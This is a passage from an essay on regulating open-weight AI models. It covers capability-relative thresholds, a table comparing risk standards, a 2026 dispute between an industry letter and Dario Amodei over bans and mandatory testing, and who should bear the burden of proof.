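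Another weakness is that the scrutiny a model receives depends partly on other developers' models. A model that surpasses the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one that is well behind them needs only simplified evaluation. This saves effort when a model adds nothing to what people can already get. But suppose a developer finishes a model in January, when it is level with the best closed models, and waits to release it until a much better closed model appears in June. The open model now qualifies for lighter scrutiny, even though its weights are the same and the closed model's filters may still keep that model's abilities from attackers.

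In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this kind of comparison a "moving target". They discuss gpt-oss, which OpenAI published after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each release then became one of the existing models with which developers could compare the next. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can accumulate and recommend reviewing the threshold from time to time, but they don't set a limit for all releases combined.

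The following table compares the standards.

| Standard | Victims or ability named | Probability stated? | Open weights treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, individual limit for the public | Death of one person | Yes: 1 in 10,000 a year | Does not apply |
| HSE, limit for major accidents | 50 or more deaths in one event | Yes: 1 in 5,000 a year | Does not apply |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No | No separate threshold |
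| New York's RAISE Act | 100 deaths or serious injuries in the 2025 bill; final text close to California's | No | No separate threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers of ability that each company defines | No common figure | Same duties for systemic risk; more weight on safeguards before release |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | No separate levels |
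| Tse and colleagues | Dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks | No | Yes: lower thresholds and tests after harmful fine-tuning |

Only HSE states how likely a harm must be before it is intolerable. It could do so because engineers have long records of leaking valves and failing pumps, whereas AI developers have no such records for man-made epidemics. This justifies the lack of a precise estimate but not the lack of a target, because a regulator can decide that a 1-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths is too high before anyone knows how to measure that chance, and can then require more caution where the estimates are poor.

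### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that several leaders of AI companies opposed a ban, including Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who shared an industry letter defending open weights. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and available from Microsoft. Google and OpenAI signed it over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but more than 230 companies and organisations eventually did.

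The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against prohibition. They say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. They also say closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

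The argument about shared dependence is good, and non-users have as much reason to care about it as customers do. Waiting for demonstrated harms is harder to accept. Nobody can recall published weights, so harm to the first victims could only justify a rule about the next release. The signatories' demand is much more reasonable if a laboratory test of what a modified model can do counts as demonstrating harm, but the letter leaves this unclear.

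Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Anthropic published the statement. He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers. To address misuse, he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks, and alignment risks, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

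Amodei and the signatories both oppose a general ban, and the letter contains no objection to testing as such. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. He worries that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. The answer may well differ between fields, because a hospital can fix a software flaw within months of learning about it, but nobody can immunise eight billion people that quickly.

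Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computing power or build products on free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei's proposal would also cost Anthropic money, because the tests would cover its models. But a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily than a small one, which is why the exemption for less capable models matters.

His proposal leaves out what should happen after a test. He writes that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". A test can show that a model helps novices complete three more steps of a dangerous procedure, but not whether three is too many, because that depends on how much risk other people may be made to bear. If testing were compulsory but had no pass mark, the public would be better informed, but the developer would still decide whether the risk was acceptable.

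Others have tried to define the threshold in words. Buytaert sets two conditions for blocking a release, which concern catastrophic harm, a category from which he excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. In *Responsibility follows control*, he also wrote that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed his threshold, though he thought one eventually would. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues for restricting open models only on evidence that warrants confidence, and it treats the reliability of an estimate as part of the risk itself.

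When the evidence is poor, the burden of proof determines who loses. If regulators must show with confidence that a model is dangerous, models of uncertain safety get released, and non-users suffer from any mistake. Häggström wants developers to prove safety instead, which would delay those models, and people who would have benefited from them would lose out. A developer can end a needless delay but can't undo a mistaken upload. This is a reason to put more of the burden on developers when the possible harm is very great. The argument is weaker when the harm is modest and the model would do a lot of good in the meantime.

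Operators of Britain's most hazardous chemical sites already carry that burden. HSE expects them to submit a safety report demonstrating that they have taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and it asks for more rigorous analysis the closer a risk comes to being intolerable. For each danger, the operator has to say what more it could do and why it has not done it, but it doesn't have to prove that an accident is impossible. A developer could answer the same two questions before publishing a model's weights, even without a reliable estimate of the risk. For many models, the answer to the first would be that the developer could offer access through its own servers instead.
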